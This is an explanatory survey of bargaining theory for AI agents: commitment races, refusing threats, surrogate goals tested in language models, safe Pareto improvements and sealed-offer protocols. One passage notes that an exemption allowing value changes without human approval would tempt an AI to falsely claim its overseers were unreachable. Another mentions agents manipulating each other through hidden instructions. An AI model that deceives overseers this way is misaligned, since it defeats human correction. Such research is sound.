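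Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied commitments that last for a single round and cost slightly more the larger the demand. The agents take turns to make offers, and they reach agreement immediately. The proposer doesn't need to bind itself, since it can offer what it likes. The responder binds itself to the largest share that the proposer would rather give up than wait for the next round. If a deal loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay and there can be many rounds, the responder gets about 5.26 out of 10 and the proposer 4.74. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed.

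Some evidence from real disputes fits the idea of fading commitments. Miettinen cites a study of American strikes which found that a strike was about as likely to end in any given week, however long it had lasted. Models in which bargainers gradually discover each other's private information predict instead that a strike becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. But a study of health insurance claims in Britain found that settlement did become more likely with time, so no single explanation covers all disputes.

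### More than two parties

The effect of commitments in a group depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models a group in which each member tries, at the start of every round, to bind itself to reject anything below a chosen share. Each attempt fails with some probability, and a randomly drawn member then proposes a division.

If a deal requires everyone's agreement, there is always an equilibrium in which all members make the most aggressive demands they can. They then reach a deal only if at most one member's attempt to commit to a demand succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three members reach a deal in half of all rounds, and ten members do so in only about one round in 93.

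The delay disappears if the group can act without every member's consent, even if all but one must agree. A proposer leaves out whoever demands the most, so members undercut each other until they gain nothing by binding themselves. Miettinen points out that this competition can't arise between two parties, because a deal between two always needs both. However, majority voting also lets the group impose a bad deal on whoever loses the vote.

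More reliable commitments can help a group that needs unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg found that an equilibrium without delay exists only if commitments hold often enough, and that larger groups need more reliable commitments. When everyone makes a moderate demand, a member might demand more in the hope of taking whatever becomes available if someone else's commitment fails. If commitments seldom fail, that chance doesn't justify the risk. Members pay no fee to bind themselves to a fair share, whereas the agents in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model do.

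### Avoiding the race by not looking

An agent can't give in to a commitment it doesn't know about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents therefore have no need to hurry. An agent that refuses to look at others' commitments until it has bound itself can take its time deciding what to demand. It only has to decide before its reasoning becomes too complex for others to simulate, because they need to simulate it to find out what it has committed to.

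Two agents that both do this will bind themselves without seeing each other's demands. The post argues that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well, because each would allow for the other's biases as well as its own. It also proposes commitments that limit the damage from a small mistake. Each agent demands a share and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent, and if both demand two-thirds, each gets nothing.

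Not looking at each other's commitments removes the time pressure on agents but doesn't by itself make their demands moderate. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the agents don't see each other's attempts to commit, and both claim everything. Two agents that don't look could safely ask for half if commitments were free and certain to hold and each expected the other to ask for half. The post gives reasons to expect this of superintelligent agents, but those reasons are weaker for the varied and less capable agents likely to bargain first.

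The author soon worried that an agent thinking about what to demand might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, but found a more serious flaw a few days later.

Suppose A normally refuses unfair demands, but meets an agent that bound itself to take 9 of the 10 dollars without considering how A would respond. Refusing costs A 1 dollar and can't have deterred that agent. A therefore seems better off making an exception for such agents. The exception wouldn't encourage agents that know about it to make unfair demands, because it applies only to those that committed without knowing about it. But if many agents make this exception, those that bind themselves without thinking will do best, and the commitment race may return.

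A commenter on the post replied that refusing can still deter whoever created the thoughtless agent. If schemers often disguise their demands as thoughtless ones, others will learn to distrust all of them and refuse. The author thought this might be the better account, but was less sure than before that the race would end fairly. The dispute is partly about whether agents should yield to commitments at all. Some proposals have agents refuse unfair demands with a certain probability.

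### Why looking first invites higher demands

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains failures to agree without assuming that agents must either lock in a rigid demand or surrender. The model has two phases. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to rules for how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, and spend time thinking or developing better commitment devices. The bargaining phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and statements of what they will do if talks fail.

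The programs may make incompatible demands even though they can respond to each other. Bob could avoid this by looking up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, then asking for whatever hers leaves him. But if Alice's program can detect that Bob looked, she has a reason to make it demand more when he does. Looking suggests that he intends to adapt to her demand, in which case he will probably accept less.

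Suppose Alice's program demands 5 of the 10 dollars if Bob hasn't looked and 8 if he has. If Bob looks, he gets 2 for certain. If he commits blindly to demanding 5, he gets 5, or nothing if he has misjudged her and they end up in conflict. Committing blindly is better on average if the chance of conflict is below 60 per cent. He may therefore accept a substantial risk of conflict even though he could remove it by looking.

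Bob might instead write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands are incompatible. But Alice can make her program demand more from any program that backs down, so Bob again has a reason to choose one that doesn't. DiGiovanni notes that some renegotiation programs, a kind of safe Pareto improvement, avoid this problem by adjusting only if the other side hasn't raised its demand to exploit them.

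Alice and Bob also can't rely on thinking alike. If they followed exactly the same procedure, each could expect that choosing a fair demand would mean the other did too. But agents with the same theory of rational choice may still have different evidence or model the situation differently. DiGiovanni concludes that agreement isn't guaranteed, but doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable.

### Whether equilibrium analysis applies

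Most of the formal results above assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's plan is a best reply to the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers will usually do so. They could choose from an enormous range of conditional commitments, so each would be quite uncertain about the other's choice. An agent could reduce this uncertainty by finding out what the other has chosen, but this might lead to a worse deal, so each may prefer not to learn what they would need to know to reach equilibrium.

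DiGiovanni would instead treat each agent as making its own decision under uncertainty, and ask what it could reasonably believe about the other. This makes it harder to rely on reassuring results such as the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, in which the parties reach a good outcome only if they expect matching proposals.

It weakens the *q*² result less. Miettinen points out that Ellingsen and Miettinen's model can be solved by repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse whatever the other side does. Each agent needs to know the rules and be confident that the other is rational, but neither has to guess the other's plan correctly. This no longer works if attempts never fail, because three outcomes then remain and each agent has to guess which one the other expects.

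The strongest argument for equilibrium analysis is that agents can learn. DiGiovanni cites a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer on how rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium. AI agents could have far more experience to learn from than human negotiators. Copies of a few widely used models might make millions of similar deals, keep records of them all, and use standard contracts that leave little room for surprises. An agent that repeatedly made incompatible demands would lose money, and its owner would have a reason to replace it.

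DiGiovanni replies that records of past deals may be a poor guide to a new one. The earlier deals may have involved lower stakes or stronger legal protection, and the other agent may have since changed its view of how others bargain. Rational agents may also fall into several clusters, with each agent able to predict only those in its own cluster. These objections are strongest for rare, high-stakes negotiations, so equilibrium analysis is likely to be a better guide to routine trade between AI agents than to a single negotiation over something neither side has bargained over before.

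## Refusing threats and reducing the cost of failed bargains

An agent that can commit to carrying out a threat can also commit to refusing threats. It can also commit to making a failed bargain less harmful, without changing the threats or demands themselves.

### Refusing every threat

In the earlier example, Alice threatens to spend $500 to wipe out Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. Suppose Bob first puts his money under the control of a program that never pays extortionists, and Alice can read the program. If she commits to the threat anyway, she loses $500 and gains nothing. She does better to leave Bob alone, in which case he keeps his $10,000.

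As in a commitment race, the other side has to learn of the policy in time. If Alice has already posted her bond, or posts it without reading Bob's program, refusing costs him $10,000, while paying would have cost $1,000.

Suppose Bob expects to meet one would-be extortionist, who will ask for $1,000 and whose threat would cost him $10,000 if carried out. A policy of paying costs Bob $1,000. A policy of refusing costs him, on average, $10,000 times the chance that the extortionist is already committed to the threat or doesn't know about the policy, so refusing is cheaper only if that chance is below 10 per cent. But extortionists who know that Bob always pays will ask for much more. If they ask for $9,000, refusing is cheaper if that chance is below 90 per cent.

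Bob also has to distinguish threats from warnings. A homeowner who ignores a bank's letter about missed mortgage payments loses the house and deters nobody, because the bank would repossess it anyway. Extortionists can exploit this difference by making their threats look like warnings.

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a milder policy. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 dollars, and one of them thinks 5 each is fair. If the other demands 6, the first agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, so the other agent would have done better to ask for 5. The same calculation works for larger demands:

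| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average | Refuser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | accepts for certain | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | just under 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | just under 5 | 0.56 |

An agent that always refused unfair demands would get nothing in the last four rows. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule still gets something from agents that are already bound, and gives nobody a reason to make an unfair demand of it.

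The rule saves more when a refusal does more harm to the other side. In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 10 in a crash. If both swerving is the fair outcome, the other driver can swerve almost 91 per cent of the time and still leave the first with no expected gain. Alice has less to lose relative to her possible gain. She would gain $1,000 if Bob paid and lose $500 if he refused, so Bob has to refuse slightly more than two times in three to remove her expected gain. If Alice is already bound to her threat, he therefore loses about $7,000 on average, only modestly less than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

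The refuser must know the other side's payoffs to make these calculations. The other side must know the rule before it makes its demand, and trust that the random draw isn't rigged.

A small penalty may fail to deter an agent that commits itself before it knows whom it will meet. Suppose some agents accept any demand, while the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule and leave a greedy demander 10 cents worse off, on average, than a fair one. Demanding 9 dollars then earns 9 from the first group and an average of 4.90 from the second, whereas demanding 5 earns 5 from everyone. The greedy demand earns more overall if more than about 2.4 per cent of agents accept anything. If the second group always refused unfair demands, that threshold would rise to about 56 per cent. Flat refusal therefore deters such commitments more strongly, but it costs the refuser more when deterrence fails.

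### When both sides are sincere

The rule also causes deals to fail when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose A did more preparation and thinks a fair split is 6 dollars for itself and 4 for B, while B thinks they should get 5 each. A asks for 6, and B accepts about five times in six. On average A gets 5 dollars and B gets 3.33, so together they lose 1.67 of the 10 dollars available.

The loss grows with the disagreement. If each agent thinks it deserves 6, the one receiving the demand thinks the other deserves only 4, so it accepts just under two-thirds of the time. If each thinks it deserves 8, three in four deals fail. The agents could move their standards closer together after repeated refusals. But if A knows that B adjusts this way, A can gain by exaggerating what it thinks is fair.

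In 2013, Yudkowsky and the researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed a way to limit such losses without random refusals. An agent accepts a deal it considers unfair if the other side also gets less than it would from a deal the agent considers fair. In one version, each side receives the share that the other thinks it deserves, and they give up the rest. If A proposes 6–4 and B proposes 5–5, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so they lose only 1 of the 10. If each thinks it deserves 8, each gets 2. A gains nothing by exaggerating its own claim, because its share depends only on B's standard.

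### Whether updateless agents need to worry

An updateless agent, which sticks to the policy it would have chosen in advance, can refuse a threat without posting a bond. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when an ordinary agent would keep its $100. Similarly, an updateless Bob could refuse Alice's threat after seeing her bond, if refusing such threats looked like the best policy beforehand.

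Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments. Kokotajlo agreed that sensible agents would probably cope, but he was not confident that the first powerful AI systems would reason sensibly. Yudkowsky's rule describes how an agent should behave in particular games, but he did not derive it from a general decision theory that would determine what to do in others.

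Martín Soto, another AI researcher, objected that the policy that looks best in advance depends on what an agent believes about the agents it will meet. An agent that expects most others to back down may choose to be aggressive whatever it later learns, and two such agents will end up in conflict. Adapting to the other agent would avoid the conflict, but it would also invite higher demands, as in the previous section.

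Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this, but pointed out that the agent must still decide which information should affect its actions. Agents with different beliefs will decide this differently, and their policies may clash. He also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the problem. More intelligent agents may get better at exploiting each other as well as at reaching agreement, much as a stronger Go player doesn't find it easier to beat a copy of itself.

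Bob wants his refusal not to depend on Alice's threat, so that she gives up threatening, and she has the same reason to make her threat independent of his refusal. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that updatelessness doesn't remove this incentive for agents to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

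Many targets could adopt the same policy of refusing threats, and an extortionist who met only refusers would keep losing money. This would probably discourage extortionists who depend on the income, but it is less likely to deter an agent that has little to lose in a single encounter. It is therefore also worth reducing the damage done when refusal fails to deter a threat.

### Giving threats a harmless target

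A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent to redirect threats towards something harmless. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent hands over $200. Bob can instruct the agent to act as if Alice burning $100 of her own money were as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

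Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $400, and his agent gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time:

| What Alice threatens | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To run the advertisements | $110 | $260 |
| To burn $100 | $110 | $140 |

Alice does equally well either way, and Bob saves $120 on average because a refusal no longer hurts him. He pays the extortion as often as before. But Alice has no reason to get around the arrangement, as she would with a policy of refusal. Bob also doesn't need to work out which demands are fair or how likely she is to threaten him.

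This works only if the substitute does not harm Bob and costs Alice no more than the original threat. She must also believe that his agent will give in to it just as often. If she suspects that the agent will ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating the threatener for this risk by making the substitute slightly cheaper. If Bob's agent responded to a threat to burn $90 as it would to a threat of $100 of hostile advertising, Alice's average gain would rise from $110 to $113. The agent doesn't need to care about burning money in general, as long as it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

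### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could follow such a policy. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money baking pineapple pizzas.

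The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- **The three-step procedure with extra training** used a model trained specifically to do the rewriting.
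- **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, taught a model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.

The three-step procedure ran each step in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision received only an ordinary threat. If it had been told that the threat was harmless to the user, it might have refused more often, and a threatener would then have had a reason to return to the original threat.

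The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all much less capable than today's leading models. Only GPT-3.5 received the extra training. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They then compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so with that model the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

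Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the methods changed the models' choices when money was burning but nobody had threatened to burn it. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop the burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and more than 10 when they didn't. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on test scores and was the best method overall.

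The study is good evidence that a language model can treat two threats alike, but weaker evidence about how it would behave in real disputes. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to make the responses more varied and sensible. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The study also didn't test whether threateners would trust a surrogate goal enough to threaten that instead, which they must do for Bob to benefit.

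### Replacing the outcome of a failed bargain

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Neither country has to moderate its claim or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

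DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, showed how programs that read each other could make such changes. Their example has two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting (assistant 1's payoff comes first):

| | Assistant 2: slot 1 | Assistant 2: slot 2 | Assistant 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
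| Assistant 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant is confident that the other will yield, both may insist on their favourite slot, and no meeting takes place. A renegotiation program adds a second stage to the bargaining. It contains a default program, which makes the assistant's ordinary demands, and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. It then works as follows:

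1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that each program proposes for that outcome. A replacement must leave neither side worse off.
4. If the two proposals match, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

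Suppose each assistant insists on its own favourite slot by default, but both lists replace a missed meeting with slot 3. Each assistant then gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults had led to a meeting in slot 1 or slot 2, the programs would have kept that result.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme example. Agent A demands half the influence over the values of a future AI. Agent B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both also propose that if they can't agree, they will each try to take control without using the device. Their demands are incompatible, so they still fight, but B doesn't set off the device.

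DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that an agent loses nothing by turning its default program into a renegotiation program, if it is certain the other side won't punish it for this. If the other program doesn't propose the same replacement, that program responds as it would have to the default. If both propose the same replacement, the replacement is at least as good for both agents. The proof doesn't require the agents to predict each other correctly, so it avoids DiGiovanni's objection to relying on Nash equilibrium.

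### Why nobody does worse than by conceding

The two sides may still disagree, this time about which replacement to use. In the territorial dispute, the stronger country might accept only a lottery based on each side's odds of winning the war, while the weaker one insists on a fifty-fifty draw.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solved this by letting each program offer a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the defaults apply. The agents have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

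According to the main theorem, under certain assumptions, agents will choose programs that guarantee each of them at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. In a simple dispute, an agent's worst efficient outcome is to give the other side everything it wants. For each assistant, this means accepting the other's favourite slot, for a payoff of 1.

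Suppose assistant 1 expects the meeting to fail and considers adding replacements to its set. It can safely add every outcome that gives assistant 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. These range from slot 3 to slot 1, including lotteries between them. None gives assistant 2 more than it would get by conceding, so the offer gives assistant 2 no reason to bargain harder. If assistant 2 accepts one of them, both are better off than if the meeting had failed, and if it rejects them all, assistant 1 has lost nothing.

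Assistant 2 can reason the same way and add every outcome that gives assistant 1 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Both sets then include the outcome in which each assistant gets 1, so the assistants meet in slot 3 even if they agree on nothing else. Each gets what it would have got by conceding fully, without having to lower its demand.

Assistant 1 can't safely be more generous. Suppose it also offered an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each side. If assistant 2 would otherwise have accepted slot 1, which is worth 1 to it, it would now have a reason to hold out for the lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that no higher guarantee is possible in general, because agents with some beliefs would not choose programs that guaranteed more.

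Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the 2013 proposal by Yudkowsky and Armstrong gives the same guarantee if everyone follows it. The paper's theorem adds conditions under which each agent would choose to take part.

The guarantee helps most when conflict is worse than surrender. In the ordinary 10-dollar game it adds nothing, because an agent gets nothing whether it concedes everything or the talks fail. But suppose both agents have made threats that would cost each of them 6 dollars if talks failed. The guarantee then raises the worst result from −6 to 0. It could prevent a war that destroys both sides, but it wouldn't make an unequal deal fairer.

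### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires agents to choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and read each other's code exactly. They must also prefer the more accommodating program when two seem equally good. Most importantly, each must be certain that offering the extra replacements won't make the other side less willing to accept outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. Macé and colleagues consider this last requirement mild, because the offer gives the other side nothing to gain by bargaining harder.

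The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious. An agent might base its demands on a crude fact about the other side, such as whether it uses renegotiation at all, and demand more from any agent that does. The Center also identifies a flaw in the program behind the theorem. The program offers its fallback to any program of the same type, including one that bargains more aggressively because the fallback is available, so the aggressor risks little. Withholding the fallback from such programs appears to fix the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed that the mathematics works.

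A related danger is that agents will make larger demands once failure costs them less. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars for certain or demand 8, with a 70 per cent chance of success. If failure would cost the agent 6 dollars, the demand is worth 3.80 on average, so the agent takes the 5. If a fallback reduces the cost of failure to zero, the demand is worth 5.60, so the agent demands 8. The other agent's average payoff then falls from 5 dollars to 1.40, so that agent would have done better to refuse the fallback.

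Agents will therefore want evidence that taking part won't raise the other side's demands. The agenda describes two tests for this. The weaker test requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The stronger test also requires that demand to match the one it would have made if it had known all along that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent passes the weaker test, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of a fallback. Researchers disagree about whether the stronger test is necessary.

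### How early commitments could rule this out

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but that earlier systems or their developers might first make crude commitments that rule these improvements out. For example, if Alice forfeits her bond unless she presses the button that destroys Bob's savings, she can't accept a harmless substitute, even if both of them would prefer one. A bond that also allowed an agreed substitute would have made her original threat just as believable.

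The order of commitments can matter too. If Bob's agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, it still cares about the threats it will face when it makes that decision. But if Bob sets his demands after his agent has adopted the goal, he knows that any threats will be harmless to him, so he has less reason to keep his demands moderate. Alice may then refuse to switch to the harmless threat. According to the agenda, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

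If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, this sensible rule could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when a conflict has left no humans to ask. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. But this exception would give an AI a reason to claim that its overseers were unreachable, so developers would need a reliable way to check such claims.

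The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to give AI companies a list of warning signs. It acknowledges that this could backfire if models became so reluctant to commit that they also delayed commitments to safe Pareto improvements. Agents can avoid the simplest mistakes without first settling how they will bargain. When they bind themselves to a threat or demand, they can include a clause that lets them accept a less harmful substitute if the other side agrees to it and hasn't raised its own demands in response.

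## Sealed offers and other ways to limit what agents can bind

The operator of a commitment device can restrict how agents use it. One rule requires both sides to fix their offers before either sees the other's, so neither can exploit the other by going first. Other rules set who must agree to a commitment, how long it lasts and the penalty for breaking it.

### How a sealed-offer exchange works

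Suppose a customer will pay 100 dollars for a job that agents A and B can only do together. The agents have to agree on how to divide the money, and if they fail, each gets nothing. A sealed-offer exchange could work like this:

1. A and B sign the rules, which include a deadline. The customer pays the 100 dollars into escrow, and each agent adds a deposit.
2. Each agent picks a demand and a long random number, and sends the escrow program a hash of the two. A hash is a short code computed from some data. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the data, or find different data with the same code.
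3. Once the program has both hashes, it accepts no changes.
4. Each agent sends its demand and random number, and the program checks that they produce the hash it received earlier.
5. If the demands add up to 100 dollars or less, the program pays each agent what it asked for and returns any remainder to the customer. Otherwise it refunds the customer in full. Either way, the agents get their deposits back.

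The random number keeps the demand secret. Without it, B could compute the hash of every whole-dollar demand from 0 to 100 and see which one matched A's.

The agent that opens its offer last already knows the other's demand. It can't change its own offer, but it can cancel the deal by refusing to open it. Suppose B locked in a demand of 30 and has since found other work worth 45. Staying silent would gain B 15, so the rules need to make a silent agent forfeit a deposit of more than 15. Ideal Labs' *Timelock Auction* avoids this problem by having bidders encrypt their bids so that a key released by the network at the deadline can open them without the bidders' help.

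### What to demand

Neither agent can adjust its demand to the other's, so A has to guess what B will demand. Suppose A thinks B will demand 50 dollars with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise. If A demands 50, it gets a deal only when B also demands 50, so it receives 0.8 × 50 = 40 dollars on average. If A demands 30, it always gets a deal and receives 30 dollars. But if B's two demands are equally likely, demanding 50 gets A only 25 dollars on average, so A does better to demand 30.

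| A's demand | A's average if B demands 50 with probability 0.8 | A's average if B demands 50 with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

The two lower demands are equally good when the probability is 0.6. The exchange can still waste a lot of money. If both agents demand 50 with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise, 36 per cent of their exchanges fail.

The last row shows the effect of sealing. If A could show B an irrevocable demand for 99 dollars before B chose, B could only take 1 dollar or get nothing, so A would get 99. In a sealed exchange, A gets nothing by demanding 99 unless B asks for 1 dollar or less. A would prefer demanding 99 to a demand worth 40 only if it thought this was more than 40 per cent likely.

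In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, agents claim everything because a rival's attempt to commit might fail. Sealing also removes this reason, since both offers are certain to bind. An agent that claims all 100 dollars gets the money only if the other agent asks for nothing.

The rule for unclaimed money also affects how much agents demand. If A demands 30 and B demands 50, the customer gets 20 back. Suppose the agents shared that 20 equally instead. If B demands 50 with probability 0.8, a demand of 30 would then be worth 38 to A on average. A demand of 50 would be better only if that probability were above 0.75. Sharing the remainder makes cautious demands more attractive and clashes less likely, but the customer loses the remainder.

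### Pledges that defeat the seal

A can defeat the seal and restore its ultimatum by binding itself publicly before the exchange begins. For example, it could post a separate bond of 100 dollars, which it forfeits if its opened offer shows a demand below 99. Any lower demand would then leave A with a loss, whatever B did, while a demand for 99 would risk nothing. Once B has checked the bond, it knows that A's sealed offer will demand 99 dollars, so it can do no better than ask for 1.

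In a badly designed exchange, A wouldn't even need the bond. If B can see A's hash before locking its own offer, A can send B its demand and random number. B can check them against the hash and see that A is already bound to 99. The program should therefore keep both hashes hidden until it has received both offers.

Hiding the opened offers as well would make a separate bond harder to enforce, because the bond's holder couldn't see what A had demanded. But the holder might learn this from the payment, and A would willingly prove it. To prevent this, the exchange would have to pay A in a way that kept A from proving how much it received, which is difficult on a public ledger.

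B can protect itself by locking its offer before A makes a pledge. If the program reveals that B has locked an offer but not its contents, A knows that a pledge can no longer influence B. Agents still have a reason to lock first, but doing so only protects them from the other's pledges. The first to lock can't dictate terms, because the other agent doesn't know what it has demanded.

Sealing hides the agents' demands but does nothing about threats of harm if those demands clash. Suppose A has bound itself to make B lose a further 20 dollars if the exchange fails. B is choosing between demanding 30 and 50 dollars, and expects A to demand either 50 or 70. Without the threat, B should demand 50 if it thinks A is more than 60 per cent likely to demand 50 too. With the threat, B needs to be more than 71 per cent sure.

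### What existing proposals bind

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes negotiation rules for two standards that AI agents already use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to external tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets agents negotiate and delegate tasks to each other. Neither standard checks whether agents follow any particular rules when they negotiate.

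One of the two proposed schemas, or message templates, covers alternating offers. Every offer carries a turn number and a deadline that neither side can change once the task exists. An agent that makes its own terms worse two turns in a row must give a reason. The other covers sealed-bid auctions, where each bidder sends the auctioneer a bid and a hash, then later reveals the bid again with the random number used to make the hash. A program between the agents returns any message that breaks the rules to its sender.

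The hashes stop bidders from changing their bids, but the auctioneer sees the bids before the deadline and could leak them. Two agents exchanging sealed demands without a trusted auctioneer would have to leave the demand out of the first message. The schemas control only how agents negotiate, so something else has to hold the money and enforce the deal. They contain no message type for threats, but an agent could send a threat by another route.

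Albayaydh and Zhao tested the alternating-offers schema on two Llama language models, running 30 negotiations per model under each set of rules. Every negotiation that used the schema ended in a deal. In free conversation, the models reached deals in 90 and 93 per cent of negotiations, although a reading of the transcripts suggested that the lower figure was really about 97 per cent. Checking the messages made the results more consistent, but didn't clearly improve them on average.

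*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend money within limits their owners set. When two agents agree on a purchase, both sign a record of the buyer, seller, item, price, currency, delivery deadline and arbitrator. The record also states whether the deal requires escrow and includes a random number to make it unique. The agents can cancel until someone funds the escrow. AESP never holds the money, so a separate escrow contract has to enforce the record.

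AESP checks each payment against the owner's limits before the agent signs, and asks the owner to review any that break them. Wang considers hijacked agents, dishonest trading partners and outsiders who track payments, but not extortion. The limits would still help against extortion. Under the paper's example settings, an agent can pay at most 100 units at a time and 500 a day without the owner's approval, and only to approved addresses.

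A spending limit can also support an ultimatum. A buyer whose agent can't pay more than 100 is in a similar position to Schelling's house buyer after his bet. The AESP limit is less convincing, because the owner can approve a larger payment, and a seller that knows this may hold out for one.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The July version included a sealed auction for hiring agents. Each seller submitted a hash of its price, its bond and a random number, then revealed all three after the deadline. The seller with the lowest price won but received the second-lowest price, so no seller could gain by misstating the price it would accept. Sharma advised against free-form negotiation by unsupervised agents, because one agent could manipulate another through persuasion or hidden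 instructions.

The September version, which the IETF publishes, drops the auction. Sharma says that the auction is separate from settlement, that other researchers have covered it fully, and that removing it doesn't mean it was wrong. The new version keeps a contract that both sides sign. The buyer puts the price in escrow, the seller posts a bond, and an independent verifier applies a test that both sides agreed on in advance. If the seller delivers nothing by the deadline, the buyer gets the price back and the seller loses some or all of the bond.

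PACT requires the seller to post a bond of at least *P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*, where *P* is the price, *q* is the probability that the system detects and proves cheating in time, and *E* is the amount the seller receives before anyone checks the work. With a price of 180 dollars and no early payment, a bond of 18 dollars is enough only if the system catches at least 91 per cent of cheating. If it catches half, the seller needs a bond of 180 dollars. A contract also states the most the seller can lose.

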